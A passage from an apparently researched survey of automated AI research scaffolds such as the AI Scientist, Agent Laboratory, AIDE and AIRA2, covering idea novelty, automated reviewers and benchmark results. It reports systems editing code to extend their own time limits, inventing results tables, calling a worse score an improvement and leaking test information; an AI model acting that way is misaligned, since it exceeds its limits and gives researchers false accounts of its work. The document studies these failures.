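| Human ideas | 4.84 | 6.61 | 4.55 | 5.13 | 4.68 |
| AI ideas, ranked by the model | 5.64 | 6.34 | 5.19 | 5.47 | 4.85 |
| AI ideas, chosen by a person | 5.81 | 6.44 | 5.46 | 5.55 | 5.34 |

The model's advantage in novelty was statistically significant, but Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* that its disadvantage in feasibility was not. They add that the study compared ways of selecting ideas as much as the ability to come up with them, since the model could discard thousands of ideas and each person submitted one. The human writers also didn't consider their proposals their best work, on average placing them at about the top 43% of their past ideas.

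When their scores were used to separate the better proposals from the worse ones, reviewers agreed with each other about 56% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Averages over many reviews can still reveal a difference between groups of proposals, but a single reviewer's score is a poor basis for choosing which proposal to fund.

### The same ideas after the experiments

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang randomly assigned ideas from the first study to 43 researchers, who carried them out. The researchers could adjust details such as datasets and measurements but had to keep the central idea. Each spent over 100 hours on the project and wrote a four-page paper, which other experts reviewed blind.

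Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than those for the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The AI ideas lost their earlier lead, and the human ideas now scored higher on many of the measures. With 43 projects, this is weak evidence that the human ideas were better, but stronger evidence that the first-round scores for the AI ideas were too high. Reviewers reading a paper could consider whether the method beat a sensible baseline, how much computing it needed and whether the experiment tested the claim, while readers of a proposal can assume that all of these will turn out well.

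Zhang and colleagues report a related result from MLRC-Bench, a set of machine-learning research competitions in which agents write code for their own ideas. Ratings of how innovative the methods were had a correlation of −0.06 with how well they worked. This doesn't show that the novelty ratings were wrong, since a new idea can fail, but they didn't help predict performance in those competitions.

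### Old methods under new names

The novelty scores also did not show whether ideas had been copied. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025), Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi asked 13 experts to look for the sources of 50 machine-generated research documents rather than rate how novel they seemed. The experts found that 24% of the documents either paraphrased existing work step for step or borrowed heavily from it, without crediting it. The source papers' authors confirmed these cases. Automated plagiarism detectors were poor at catching such copying.

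The student's idea of skipping the pictures with the largest errors shows how a search can miss a match like this. The idea is an existing technique for coping with wrong labels, often called small-loss selection. Suppose a model proposes it as "adaptive surprise gating", in which training skips any example whose surprise exceeds a moving threshold. Software that checks for shared wording finds none, and a keyword search for "surprise" and "gating" brings up papers about something else. A search by embedding does better, because it finds papers on training with wrong labels, but there are hundreds of those. The one with the copied method may be no nearer than the others, because embeddings mostly reflect a text's topic rather than the steps of the method it describes.

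Someone still has to compare the two procedures and notice that "surprise" is the error and the "gate" is the skipping rule. Gupta and Pruthi's experts looked for this kind of correspondence, and some newer scaffolds try to do the same. One system in Zhang and colleagues' survey re-ranks the papers it finds by purpose, mechanism, evaluation and application before a model judges novelty. It agreed with experts on 81% of ideas, but the test included only 32 ideas.

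"Novel" can mean several things, and studies often fail to distinguish them. An idea may be new to the model, in that its training data did not contain it. Asking the model is an unreliable way to check this, because it keeps no record of where it learned something. An idea may also be new in the sense that a search does not find it, but that depends on what the index covers and how the query is worded. OpenScholar's index, for example, has only open-access papers and stops in October 2024. Or the idea may be new to the field, which is what researchers normally mean.

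An idea can pass one of these tests and fail another. If a model trained in 2023 works out a method that someone published in 2024, the idea is new to the model but not to the field. A search for "adaptive surprise gating" might find nothing even though the idea is in the index. Expert reviewers come closest to judging novelty for the field, but a reviewer who scores an idea quickly is only reporting that it is new to them. This is probably how proposals with close precedents can get good novelty scores.

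### Choosing ideas by running them

Because ratings are a poor guide to which ideas work, a scaffold could instead test the ideas and keep the successful ones. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), by Si and colleagues, does this for two problems in training language models. One module proposes ideas, and another turns them into code and runs them in parallel on many processors. The scores then go back to the first module.

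One way the scaffold used the scores was evolutionary search, in which it shows the model which ideas scored well and the model proposes variations and new combinations. Within ten rounds, this cut the time needed to train a small model to a set standard from 35.9 minutes to 19.7. On the other problem, teaching a model to solve mathematical questions, it raised accuracy from 48.0% with a standard method to 69.4%. These gains were large, but progress tended to stop early, and human contributors to a public speed contest for the same kind of small model had already cut the training time to under three minutes by 2025.

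The other way was reinforcement learning, which updates the model to make high-scoring ideas more likely. This improved the average idea but not the best one, because the model converged on simple ideas that reliably gave a small gain. That is the wrong tradeoff for research, where one excellent idea matters more than many safe ones.

Running everything is expensive, and so the choice of what to run next becomes important. Choi, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *AIM*, treat the score of an idea $x$ as

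$$f(x) = v(g(x)),$$

where $g$ turns the idea into code and $v$ is the evaluator that scores the code. The aim is to find the highest $f(x)$ before the budget runs out. Their scaffold, the Agentic Idea Manager, groups the ideas so far into broad directions and ranks both the directions and the untested ideas within them. A model then decides, for each of several parallel attempts, whether to follow a promising direction or explore a neglected one. After each round, it uses the results to write new ideas, some by repairing failures and some by combining successes. Another module decides how many attempts to run at once, because running fewer at a time leaves more chances to learn from the results.

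The evaluator scores only the code, so if the coding agent implements something other than the proposed idea, the score is misleading about that idea. AIM therefore has an auditor that compares the code with the idea. When the code is valid but does something different, the auditor rewrites the idea to describe what the code does and attaches the score to the new description. It discards results that ignore the task or exploit a loophole in the evaluator. A good idea that is badly implemented still gets a low score, and the auditor can do little about that.

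Choi and colleagues tested AIM on ten tasks, such as speeding up a sorting program and developing models. It averaged 67.0% on the tasks about making programs more efficient and 55.8% on the longer ones about model development and code for graphics processors. ScientistOne, the strongest rival, scored 1.6 percentage points lower on the first group and 4.9 points lower on the second. AIM also reached ScientistOne's best score up to 3.1 times faster, so on these tasks managing ideas better improved speed more than quality. Every task came with an evaluator, and the method depends on having one that is practical to run many times.

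## The first systems that went from idea to paper, 2024

The modules described so far each automated one or two stages of a project. In 2024, Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, released a scaffold that automated nearly every stage. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu et al., 2024) describes a fixed sequence of modules that turns a small starting program into a finished machine-learning paper with a review attached. Most of the papers were weak, but the system kept its code, notes and logs, so people could trace the source of errors.

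### From template to draft

The AI Scientist needs a person to write a template before it can start. The template contains a short program that runs a small experiment from start to finish, a plotting script and a blank conference paper with section headings. Lu and colleagues prepared three templates. One trained small diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step, on sets of points in a plane. Another trained a small language model on Shakespeare and other text. The third was about grokking, in which a network suddenly starts to do well on new examples long after it has mastered its training examples. The template sets the topic, the data and the baseline, so a person has already done much of the planning.

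The idea module starts from one or two example ideas and builds an archive. In each round, the model reads the archive and proposes a different idea, with an experimental plan and scores from 1 to 10 for interestingness, feasibility and novelty. It can then search Semantic Scholar, a database of papers, for up to ten rounds, and it discards the idea if it finds something too similar. In the full design, reviews of finished papers also go into the archive to guide later ideas. Lu and colleagues left this step out of their runs so they could work on many ideas at once.

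Aider, a coding assistant that edits existing programs, then plans up to five experiments and changes the template's code to run the first. If the program crashes or takes more than two hours, Aider receives the error and can try again up to four times. After each experiment, it writes notes on the result and can revise the plan for the next one. The experiments run one after another, so the scaffold never develops two versions in parallel to choose the better one.

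Aider uses the notes and the descriptions of the plots to write the paper section by section, from the introduction to the conclusion, with instructions to use only real results. The related work section is written last. The model has 20 rounds to search Semantic Scholar for papers to cite in it, and the scaffold copies the details of each reference from the database. A final pass cuts repetition, and Aider fixes any formatting errors that stop the document from compiling.

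| Model and template | Ideas | Judged novel | Experiments worked | Papers | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, diffusion | 51 | 49 | 38 | 38 | $250 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, language | 52 | 50 | 20 | 20 | $250 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, grokking | 51 | 47 | 25 | 25 | $250 |
| GPT-4o, diffusion | 51 | 41 | 17 | 16 | $300 |
| GPT-4o, language | 52 | 44 | 30 | 16 | $300 |
| GPT-4o, grokking | 51 | 51 | 22 | 13 | $300 |

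Lu and colleagues put the cost at $10 to $15 per paper. In the table, Claude's papers cost between about $7 and $12.50 each and GPT-4o's between $19 and $23, partly because GPT-4o often wrote documents that would not compile. Model calls for coding and writing made up most of the cost, since the experiments were tiny. The novelty filter removed few ideas, and far more failed at the coding stage.

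### "Adaptive Dual-Scale Denoising"

Lu and colleagues examined one of Claude's diffusion papers in detail. The template's network took a noisy point $x$ and estimated the noise to remove from it. Claude's idea was to replace this network with two branches, $G$ for the overall shape of the data and $L$ for local detail, and to let the balance between them change with the step $t$ of the process:

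$$\text{output} = w_1(t)\,G(x,t) + w_2(t)\,L(Ux,t), \qquad w_1(t)+w_2(t)=1.$$

Here $U$ "upscales" the point from two numbers to four, and another small network learns the weights. Claude rated the idea 9 for interestingness and 8 for both feasibility and novelty, and its search found no close match.

The experiments ran, and Aider improved the weighting network after poor early results. The main metric estimated how far the generated points were from the real distribution, so lower was better. On points forming the outline of a dinosaur, this estimate fell 12.8%, from 0.989 to 0.862. Lu and colleagues checked the main numbers in the paper against the logs and found they matched.

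But the upscaling did nothing useful. The code computed four numbers and passed only the first two to $L$, so the "local" branch received a linear transformation of the same point and had no special access to detail. Lu and colleagues suspect that the gain came from having two sub-networks that could specialise, a design known as a mixture of experts. The gain may also come from size, since the two branches together are larger than the network they replaced, and the system often fails to control for this.

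The model made other errors when writing the draft. On a dataset of two crescents, the measure got worse, from 0.090 to 0.093, but the draft described this as a "3.3% improvement". The model had no way of knowing what type of processor was used, and the draft named the wrong one. The draft also had only nine references.

The automated reviewer gave the paper 5 out of 10 and rejected it. Its review criticized the simple datasets, the amount of computing required and the limited theory, and listed a question about how upscaling affected the local branch. It did not detect that the upscaling was broken. The mistake was in the code, and the reviewer had only the text of the paper.

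Some runs had worse problems. A few ideas for the language template made the results look impressive by leaking information about the text the model was supposed to predict. When experiments exceeded the time limit, the system sometimes edited the code to extend it. After an early instruction to always include ablations, it occasionally invented a whole table of results. Lu and colleagues advise readers to treat the papers as hints of promising ideas and to check the code before trusting a result.

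### The automated reviewer

The reviewer follows the review form of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. A model reads the paper's text and returns scores, strengths, weaknesses and a decision. The scaffold collects five such reviews from the same model, then calls it a sixth time to act as the conference's area chair, read all five and make the final decision.

Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, rebuilt this reviewer with OpenAI's o4-mini and compared its decisions with those of ICLR, another leading conference. Their cleanest test used papers from 2025, after the model's training data ended. Let $TP$ and $TN$ be the numbers of papers that the reviewer correctly accepts and correctly rejects, $FP$ the number it wrongly accepts and $FN$ the number it wrongly rejects. Then

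$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{TP+FN}+\frac{TN}{TN+FP}\right), \qquad \text{false-positive rate} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN}.$$

Conferences reject most papers, so a reviewer that rejected everything would usually be right, but its balanced accuracy would be only 0.5, the same as guessing.

The human figures come from a 2021 experiment in which the NeurIPS organisers sent about a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees. If one committee's decisions are taken as correct, the other accepted 99 of the 206 papers it should have accepted and rejected 462 of the 558 it should have rejected.

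| | Human committee | Automated reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Share of good papers accepted | 48% | 83% |
| Share of bad papers rejected | 83% | 48% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| False-positive rate | 0.17 | 0.52 |

Although the committee and the automated reviewer were equally accurate, the committee rejected half of the good papers and the automated reviewer accepted half of the bad ones. Either error might be tolerable for a conference, but leniency is much more harmful in a system that grades its own papers, most of which are bad.

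Suppose a scaffold writes 100 papers and 5 deserve acceptance. At these rates, the automated reviewer would accept about 4 of the 5 and 49 of the other 95, so more than nine in ten of its acceptances would be mistakes. A human committee would accept about 2 of the 5 and 16 of the others. Most of its acceptances would also be mistakes, but it would accept only a third as many bad papers. The automated reviewer is useful for discarding about half of the bad papers, but its acceptance is weak evidence that a paper is good.

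The papers at both conferences were mainly written by people, and the error rates may be higher on machine-written papers with invented results. Yamada and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with humans is also inexact, because the two conferences had different submissions.

The reviewer's strictness depends heavily on its settings. In a smaller test, adding an instruction to reject when unsure cut the share of bad papers accepted from 0.45 to 0.18 but raised the share of good papers rejected from 0.15 to 0.41. Balanced accuracy hardly changed, and Yamada and colleagues kept the version without the instruction. The choice of model mattered even more, since GPT-4o rejected 88% of the good papers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 74% of the bad ones.

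Lower scores from a rebuilt reviewer weaken one of the main claims from 2024. Lu and colleagues reported that, according to their reviewer, a few papers exceeded the acceptance threshold of a top conference. Their reviewer gave Claude's diffusion papers an average score of 3.82 and a top score of 6, which is about the average for an accepted paper. The rebuilt reviewer gave what appears to be the same set of papers an average of 2.97 and a top score of 4.

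### An independent evaluation

In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) ran the system on a topic of their own, reducing the energy used by recommender systems, which suggest films or products. They wrote a template that trained a simple recommender on a public set of film ratings. They supplied two example ideas, and the system, using GPT-4o, added ten.

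It marked all 12 ideas as novel. One that it generated itself was micro-batching, a well-known technique that trains a model on small groups of examples. Another, which it had been given as an example, was e-fold cross-validation, a recent way to save computing when estimating a model's accuracy. Semantic Scholar had papers about it under exactly that name, but the search missed them and the finished draft didn't cite them. The experts in Gupta and Pruthi's study had the harder task of recognising old methods under new names.

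Five of the 12 experiments failed because of coding errors. Lu and colleagues' runs with GPT-4o had been no more reliable: 69 of the 136 ideas that passed the novelty filter led to working experiments. Code that ran could also be wrong. The e-fold experiment was supposed to test four values of a setting called $e$, but the code left it at 2 throughout. The code also never reran the baseline, and the new method appeared more accurate than the method it was meant to approximate with less computation.

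Four of the seven finished papers contained wrong or invented numbers. The median paper had five references, and one still had the placeholder "Conclusions Here". Another paper presented a cut in training time from 116 to 115 seconds as evidence of energy efficiency, although memory use had gone up. Beel and colleagues compare the papers to the work of an unmotivated undergraduate rushing to meet a deadline. Lu and colleagues had compared one paper to the work of an early-stage researcher, but they had selected that paper, which Claude wrote, as their case study.

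The system's reviewer rejected all seven papers, but it did so for reasons such as the use of a single dataset and missed the most serious faults. It also rejected nine of ten papers written by people, including at least four of the five that a conference had accepted. This is consistent with Lu and colleagues' validation, in which GPT-4o's direct verdicts rejected 76% of accepted papers. Their results were much better when they ignored the verdicts and accepted any paper with a score of at least 6.

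The model calls cost $42, or $6 per paper. People also spent 25 hours, about three and a half per paper, mostly writing the template. Beel and colleagues still found this remarkably cheap, and estimated that an undergraduate would need 20 to 40 hours to produce a similar paper. Their test covered only one template and one small dataset, so the failure rates are rough estimates.

### Agent Laboratory

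A person could have caught many of these errors between stages. *Agent Laboratory* (Schmidgall, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes a scaffold that allows such checks. The person supplies the research idea, and model instances with job titles such as "PhD", "Postdoc" and "ML Engineer" review the literature, agree on a plan, prepare data, run experiments, interpret the results and write a report. In autonomous mode, each stage starts when the previous one ends. In co-pilot mode, the scaffold stops after every stage so that the person can approve the work or send it back with notes, such as a request to include a missing paper.

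The coding module keeps a small collection of its best programs. It edits or rewrites one of them, runs it, tries up to three times to fix any crash, and asks a model to score from 0 to 1 how well the code and output match the plan. The writing module improves its draft in a similar way, using scores from a version of Sakana's reviewer. Three reviewing instances then comment on the report, and the "PhD" instance either finishes or returns to an earlier stage. The AI Scientist could not go back in this way because its stages ran in a fixed order.

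Schmidgall and colleagues ran the autonomous mode with three models. With each model, it answered five questions, such as whether language models are sensitive to word order in multiple-choice tests. Ten doctoral students reviewed the 15 resulting papers.

| Model | Human score, out of 10 | Automated score, out of 10 | Cost per paper | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.5 | 6.2 | $2.33 | 19 minutes |
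| o1-mini | 3.8 | 6.0 | $7.51 | 1 hour |
| o1-preview | 4.0 | 5.9 | $13.10 | 1 hour 43 minutes |

The automated reviewer scored these papers at about the average for papers accepted at NeurIPS in 2024, which was 5.85, while the students scored them far below it. The reviewer and the students also ranked the models in opposite orders. With five papers per model, the ranking could be chance, but the 2.3-point gap between their overall averages is too large to ignore. One likely cause is that the writing module had already used the same kind of reviewer to choose its edits, which tuned the drafts to score well with it.

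Outside reviewers gave papers from co-pilot mode, which ran mainly on o1-mini, a score of 4.38, compared with an average of 3.8 for the autonomous papers. Technical quality rose by 0.75 on a four-point scale, while the scores for contribution and significance barely changed. Checkpoints seem to have helped people fix problems in the work but not produce more important results, though the comparison is loose because the researchers chose their own topics for half of the co-pilot papers. The researchers also found it hard to get the agents to carry out their ideas exactly. The follow-up study, *AgentRxiv* (2025), used autonomous mode.

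With GPT-4o, writing the report accounted for about three-quarters of the cost, while running the experiments cost 18 cents. The 94.3% success rate reported for GPT-4o's entire workflow is an average over seven stages. At most 60% of runs can have got through every stage, because the literature review succeeded only 60% of the time. The review often failed because the model kept requesting summaries until it ran out of steps.

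### Machine reviews at a conference

A much larger test of automated reviewing took place in late 2025 on ordinary submissions to AAAI, a major AI conference. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) produced one clearly labelled machine review for each of 22,977 papers, in less than a day and for under $1 per paper. The reviews contained no scores or recommendations, and every paper still had at least two human reviewers.

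The system examined each paper in five stages: its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could search the web for related work and run code to check calculations. It then wrote a review, criticised it and revised it.

Authors and conference reviewers returned 5,834 survey responses, each about one human or machine review. The machine reviews scored higher on six of nine criteria. Their largest advantage was in identifying technical errors, at 0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2. They did worse on the other three criteria, since they focused more on minor issues, made more technical errors of their own and gave more unhelpful suggestions. The most frequent complaint in written comments about the pilot was poor judgment of a paper's novelty and significance.

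Responding was voluntary. Authors were more enthusiastic than reviewers, perhaps because a review without a score is less threatening. Among the conference's reviewers and chairs, 47% agreed the machine review had found problems a person would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed it had missed points a person would probably have raised. Only 14% said it had changed their assessment of the paper.

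Biswas and colleagues also had a language model plant 783 errors in papers from the previous year's conference. The full system found 64% of them, compared with 43% for a single request to review the paper. It found 76% of the correctness errors but only 45% of the significance errors. The stage devoted to significance had caught 53% of the latter, but the final review omitted some of these.

Such a reviewer is more useful for listing possible faults than for deciding which papers are good. It also cannot catch errors like the bug in the student's script, so some later systems give the reviewer the code and logs as well.

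## Running experiments by tree search, 2024–2025

The first AI Scientist ran its experiments in a line, building each version of the code on the one before, so the first program limited all the later ones. Yamada, Lange and colleagues found in *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) that its experiments were often short-sighted. Suppose the student hands the image classifier over to such a system, and its first script trains a small network from scratch. Edits to that script might raise accuracy from 71% to 75%, but a network already trained on other pictures might have started at 78%. A linear run seldom abandons a working program to try a different one. A system can instead keep every version and choose which one to build on next.

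### Drafting, debugging and improving

AIDE, a scaffold that the company Weco AI released in April 2024, works this way. Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *AIDE*, treat machine-learning engineering as a search for the script $s$ with the highest score $h(s)$:

$$s^* = \arg\max_{s} h(s).$$

The score might be accuracy on validation data, which are examples held back from training. Each script is a complete program with its own score, so the scaffold can return to any of them.

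The model does three kinds of job. To draft, it writes a short plan and a new program. To debug, it reads a crashed program and the error log and repairs the fault. To improve, it makes exactly one change to a working program, such as a different training rule, so that any change in the score has a single cause. A fixed rule, not the model, decides which job comes next:

```
repeat until time runs out:
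    if there are fewer than 3 drafts:
        new = draft(task, summary of attempts)
    else if a crashed script is still worth debugging:
        new = debug(crashed script, error log)
    else:
        new = improve(best working script, summary of attempts)
    run new and record its score or error
    store new under the script it came from
return the working script with the highest score
```

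AIDE can keep trying to debug a crashed script until the chain of repairs reaches a set length. *Illuminating LLM Coding Agents* (2025) reports that the version it examines picks at random among the crashed scripts still eligible for debugging. AIDE also gives the model a summary of earlier ideas and their scores, so the model does not have to reread the whole history at every call, as a ReAct agent does.

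Eight attempts at the student's problem might form this tree, with invented scores:

```
start
|- 1 draft: small network from scratch             0.71
|- 2 draft: network trained on other pictures      crash
|  |- 4 debug: resize the pictures                 0.78
|     |- 5 improve: skip the worst fifth           0.81
|        |- 6 improve: different training rule     0.80
|        |- 7 improve: add mirrored pictures       crash
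|           |- 8 debug: use smaller batches        0.83
|- 3 draft: decision trees on colour counts        0.58
```

Attempt 6 lowered the score, so attempt 7 goes back to script 5, whereas a linear run would have continued from attempt 6. But the rule is greedy. It always tries to improve the current best script, so it never returns to the small network, even if three more changes would have made that network the best.

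### Kaggle medals

The first large independent test of AIDE was OpenAI's *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), a set of 75 past Kaggle competitions. For each competition, an agent gets the description and the data, and has 24 hours and one graphics processor to predict the answers for examples whose answers it cannot see. A program grades the predictions and finds where the score would have ranked among the human entries. The medal rules are close to Kaggle's own, and in a competition with 1,000 or more teams, a bronze requires a place in the top 10%.

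| Scaffold | Model | Attempts that won a medal |
|---|---|---|
| AIDE | o1-preview | 16.9% |
| AIDE | GPT-4o | 8.7% |
| OpenHands, a general coding agent | GPT-4o | 4.4% |
| The agent from MLAgentBench | GPT-4o | 0.8% |

AIDE did best of the three scaffolds with the same model, but the tree search may not be the main reason. The other two often stopped early, sometimes within minutes, although they were told to use the whole day. AIDE kept prompting the model for improvements until time ran out or it had 500 scripts. Jiang and colleagues report an even larger effect on the 22 easiest competitions, where o1-preview won medals 7.6% of the time alone and 36.4% with AIDE.

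Making several separate attempts helped more than extending a single run. With 100 hours instead of 24, GPT-4o's medal rate rose only from 8.7% to 11.8%. With six separate 24-hour attempts, it won at least one medal in 17.0% of competitions. For o1-preview, eight attempts raised the rate from 16.9% to 34.1%. The multi-attempt figures count a competition as a success if any attempt wins a medal, so a real user would still have to know which attempt to submit. The agents also had newer methods than many of the human competitors, and the models' training data may have included material about the competitions.

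### Agents and experts against the clock

RE-Bench, which the evaluation group METR published in 2024, compared agents with human experts on seven research-engineering tasks, such as speeding up a program for graphics processors and fine-tuning a small language model. Jiang and colleagues report that AIDE with o1-preview outperformed the experts within a six-hour limit because it could write and test new versions much faster. Given more time, the experts overtook it. On the graphics-processor task, AIDE found a faster program than any of nine experts did within 64 hours. It did worse on tasks with larger codebases or where one improvement took several steps, and on one of these it kept making small patches instead of trying a new strategy.

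The human scores come from 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts. Zhang and colleagues point out that the 32-hour human score is the best of four separate eight-hour attempts. One person working for all 32 hours could have built on the first day's results, so the true long-run human score may be higher.

The time at which experts overtook the agent was measured with a model from 2024, so it is now only of historical interest. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) reports that its scaffold beat the best published result on 6 of 20 machine-learning research tasks in a different test, AIRS-Bench.

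### What the search rule contributes

Jiang and colleagues suggest that AIDE fell behind the experts because its greedy rule got stuck. If so, a rule that explores more should help. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) tests this by changing the search rule and the editing steps separately. The experiments used the 22 easiest MLE-bench competitions, mostly with the open model DeepSeek R1.

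One of their alternatives was Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play board games. Starting at the root, the scaffold repeatedly moves to the child $v$ of the current script $u$ with the highest value of

$$Q(v) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log N(u)}{N(v)}},$$

where $Q(v)$ is the average score of the attempts in that branch, $N$ counts visits and $c$ sets how much to explore. Take $c = 0.25$ and a parent with 10 visits. A branch that averages 0.80 over 7 visits gets $0.80 + 0.14 = 0.94$, and one that averages 0.76 over 2 visits gets $0.76 + 0.27 = 1.03$. The scaffold tries the second branch, because it knows less about it. Toledo and colleagues also tried evolutionary search.

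With AIDE's own editing steps, none of this made much difference. Three settings of $c$, including zero, gave nearly the same medal rate. Toledo and colleagues concluded that the editing steps were holding the search back, and rewrote them in three ways:

- The instructions ask for simple changes to a script at first and more ambitious ones after several attempts.
- When improving a script, the model sees only the other changes already tried on that script, which encourages variety. When debugging, it sees the whole chain of earlier repairs, so that it doesn't undo one fix to make another.
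- The instructions encourage the model to reason at length before answering.

| Change | Medal rate before | Medal rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Same AIDE method, better software environment (o1-preview) | 35.2% | 45.9% |
| New editing steps, still greedy (DeepSeek R1) | 39.8% | 45.5% |
| Monte Carlo search with the new steps (DeepSeek R1) | 45.5% | 47% |

The search rule, which gives the method its name, contributed least. The largest gain came from running the same method in a more reliable environment. That row used a different model, so the gains aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that a scaffold's published score depends a good deal on plain engineering.

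Later designs have nevertheless focused largely on improving the search. *ScienceFlow* (2026) describes several of them, including MLEvolve, which replaces the tree with a graph so that a script can draw on others from distant branches. *FML-bench* (2026) compared six agents on 18 research tasks and found that a simple greedy one nearly matched the best tree search. Greedy search tended to do better where improvements were common, and broader search where they were rare. An agent that started greedy and explored more widely once progress stalled outperformed all six.

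Reusing earlier work helps. In experiments by Hambardzumyan and colleagues, eight parallel workers that began every attempt from scratch beat an average of 65.2% of human entries after 72 hours. One worker that built on earlier programs beat 63.5%, and eight that shared their programs beat 76.0%.

### Picking the luckiest program

Any search that returns its highest-scoring program has a further problem, because the scores contain luck. Suppose a scaffold writes twenty programs that are all equally good, with a true accuracy of 0.80, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.01. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the best of $n$ measured scores averages

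$$0.80 + 0.01\,m_n,$$

where $m_n$ is the average of the largest of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. For twenty programs, $m_{20} \approx 1.87$ and the best score averages about 0.819. The search appears to have gained almost two percentage points when it has gained nothing, and a fresh measurement of the winner would average 0.80 again. For 100 programs the best score averages 0.825, and for AIDE's maximum of 500 it averages 0.830. A longer search therefore makes the reported score look better even if the programs don't improve.

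The error also makes real improvements hard to detect. If one of the twenty programs has a true accuracy of 0.81, it will get the highest measured score only about 23% of the time.

Toledo and colleagues measured how much this lowered medal rates. Over 24 hours, the medal rate estimated from AIDE's validation scores kept rising, while its actual medal rate levelled off and then fell slightly. When the researchers left the search unchanged but picked the final program by its test score, medal rates rose by 9 to 13 percentage points. Users can't do this because the test answers are hidden, but it shows that the agents had often written a better program than the one they submitted. Submitting the three programs with the best validation scores, and counting only the best result, raised the medal rate by about 10 points.

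Toledo and colleagues called the problem overfitting, meaning that the programs had gradually adapted too closely to the validation data. Hambardzumyan and colleagues, an overlapping team, later traced most of it to inconsistent measurement. In the earlier scaffolds, each program split the data in its own way and reported its own score. A program could get the best score because its split was easy or its scoring code had a bug, and one such bug produced perfect scores that ruined the rest of a search.

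The AIRA2 scaffold splits the labelled data once. The agents train on 80%, the scaffold scores every program on a hidden 10% during the search, and it uses the last 10% only to choose the final program. Because every program is scored on the same examples, a hard sample lowers all the scores instead of favouring one program.

| Share of human entries beaten, on average | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
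|---|---|---|
| Programs report their own scores | 56.8% | 56.3% |
| Fixed, hidden splits | 71.8% | 76.0% |

Choosing the winning program on the last 10% was hardly better than choosing it on the data that had guided the search. This is good evidence that the programs had not overfitted those data much, though Hambardzumyan and colleagues expect they might in longer searches.

Better models and scaffolds have together raised scores substantially. On a 30-competition subset of MLE-bench, AIDE with o1-preview won medals 12.5% of the time. CobraAgent, using Gemini 3.1 models, had the highest rate in Hambardzumyan and colleagues' comparison, at 78.9%. *MARS* (2026), which can run two search trees at once, reports a medal rate of 62.7%.

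### The AI Scientist without a template

Sakana AI's second AI Scientist adapted AIDE's search to research questions, most of which don't come with a score as Kaggle competitions do. It also removed the need for the template that people had to write for the first version. People still supply a broad topic and a list of example datasets. The system searches the literature while writing a proposal much like a paper's abstract, then writes its own code from scratch, usually with public datasets.

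The experiments run in four stages:

| Stage | Work | Ends when |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Preliminary investigation | Write a minimal program to test the idea | A version runs successfully |
| 2. Tuning | Adjust settings such as the number of training rounds | Training is stable and the code runs on at least two datasets |
| 3. Research agenda | Run the main experiments | The computing budget runs out |
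| 4. Ablations | Remove parts of the method to see what each contributes | The computing budget runs out |

The scaffold builds a separate tree of scripts for each stage. It expands several scripts at once, sometimes debugging those that crashed and otherwise developing promising ones. Each script may run for up to an hour. A vision model then inspects the plots, and if it finds a missing legend or a misleading axis, the scaffold treats the script as faulty even though it ran. At the end of a stage, a model picks the best script, which becomes the root of the next tree.

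AIDE compares scripts by a numerical score, whereas here a model chooses between them based on the measurements, the course of training and the plots. Relying on the model's judgment lets the method work on questions that have no evaluator, but a mistaken choice at the end of stage 1 affects everything that follows.

After each stage, the scaffold also repeats the chosen experiment with different random seeds and reports the mean and standard deviation. These repeats remove the luck of a single training run, but not luck in the choice of test data, which they all share.

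Yamada and colleagues found that their automated reviewer, which accepts about half of bad papers, gave papers higher scores when the search ran more experiments. They also had human reviewers assess the system's papers.

### The workshop submission

In 2025, with the organisers' consent, Sakana AI and its academic partners submitted three of the system's papers to an ICLR workshop. The workshop, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", was about the limitations of deep learning and welcomed negative results. The researchers gave the system this theme and let it generate ideas, experiments and papers. People selected the most promising outputs at each stage, including the final three papers, but did not edit the papers' content. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers submitted to the workshop came from an AI system, but not which.

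One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6, an average of 6.33, which put it in roughly the top 45% of submissions. The organisers said they would very likely have accepted it. Yamada and colleagues withdrew it because the field had not yet agreed on rules for publishing machine-written papers. They had planned from the start to withdraw any such paper. The other two scored too low for acceptance.

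The successful paper tested a change to how networks that process sequences, such as arithmetic expressions, are trained. The change penalised large shifts in a network's internal representation from one step to the next, to see whether the network would better handle new combinations of familiar parts. The penalty brought no significant improvement and sometimes did harm. According to Yamada and colleagues' earlier report, the reviewers liked the clear account of a negative result but wanted a better explanation of why the penalty should have worked. When the researchers checked the paper themselves, they found inaccurate captions, a possible overlap between datasets, and no clear statement of which part of the network the penalty applied to.

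The test showed that a system could write a whole paper, from idea to references, that satisfied workshop reviewers who did not know its origin. Yamada and colleagues say no fully machine-generated paper had done this before. But the workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% for the main conference. At the workshop's rate, three typical submissions would have about a 97% chance of at least one acceptance, and about two would be accepted on average. Yamada and colleagues judged that one of their papers met the workshop's standard and that none met the main conference's.

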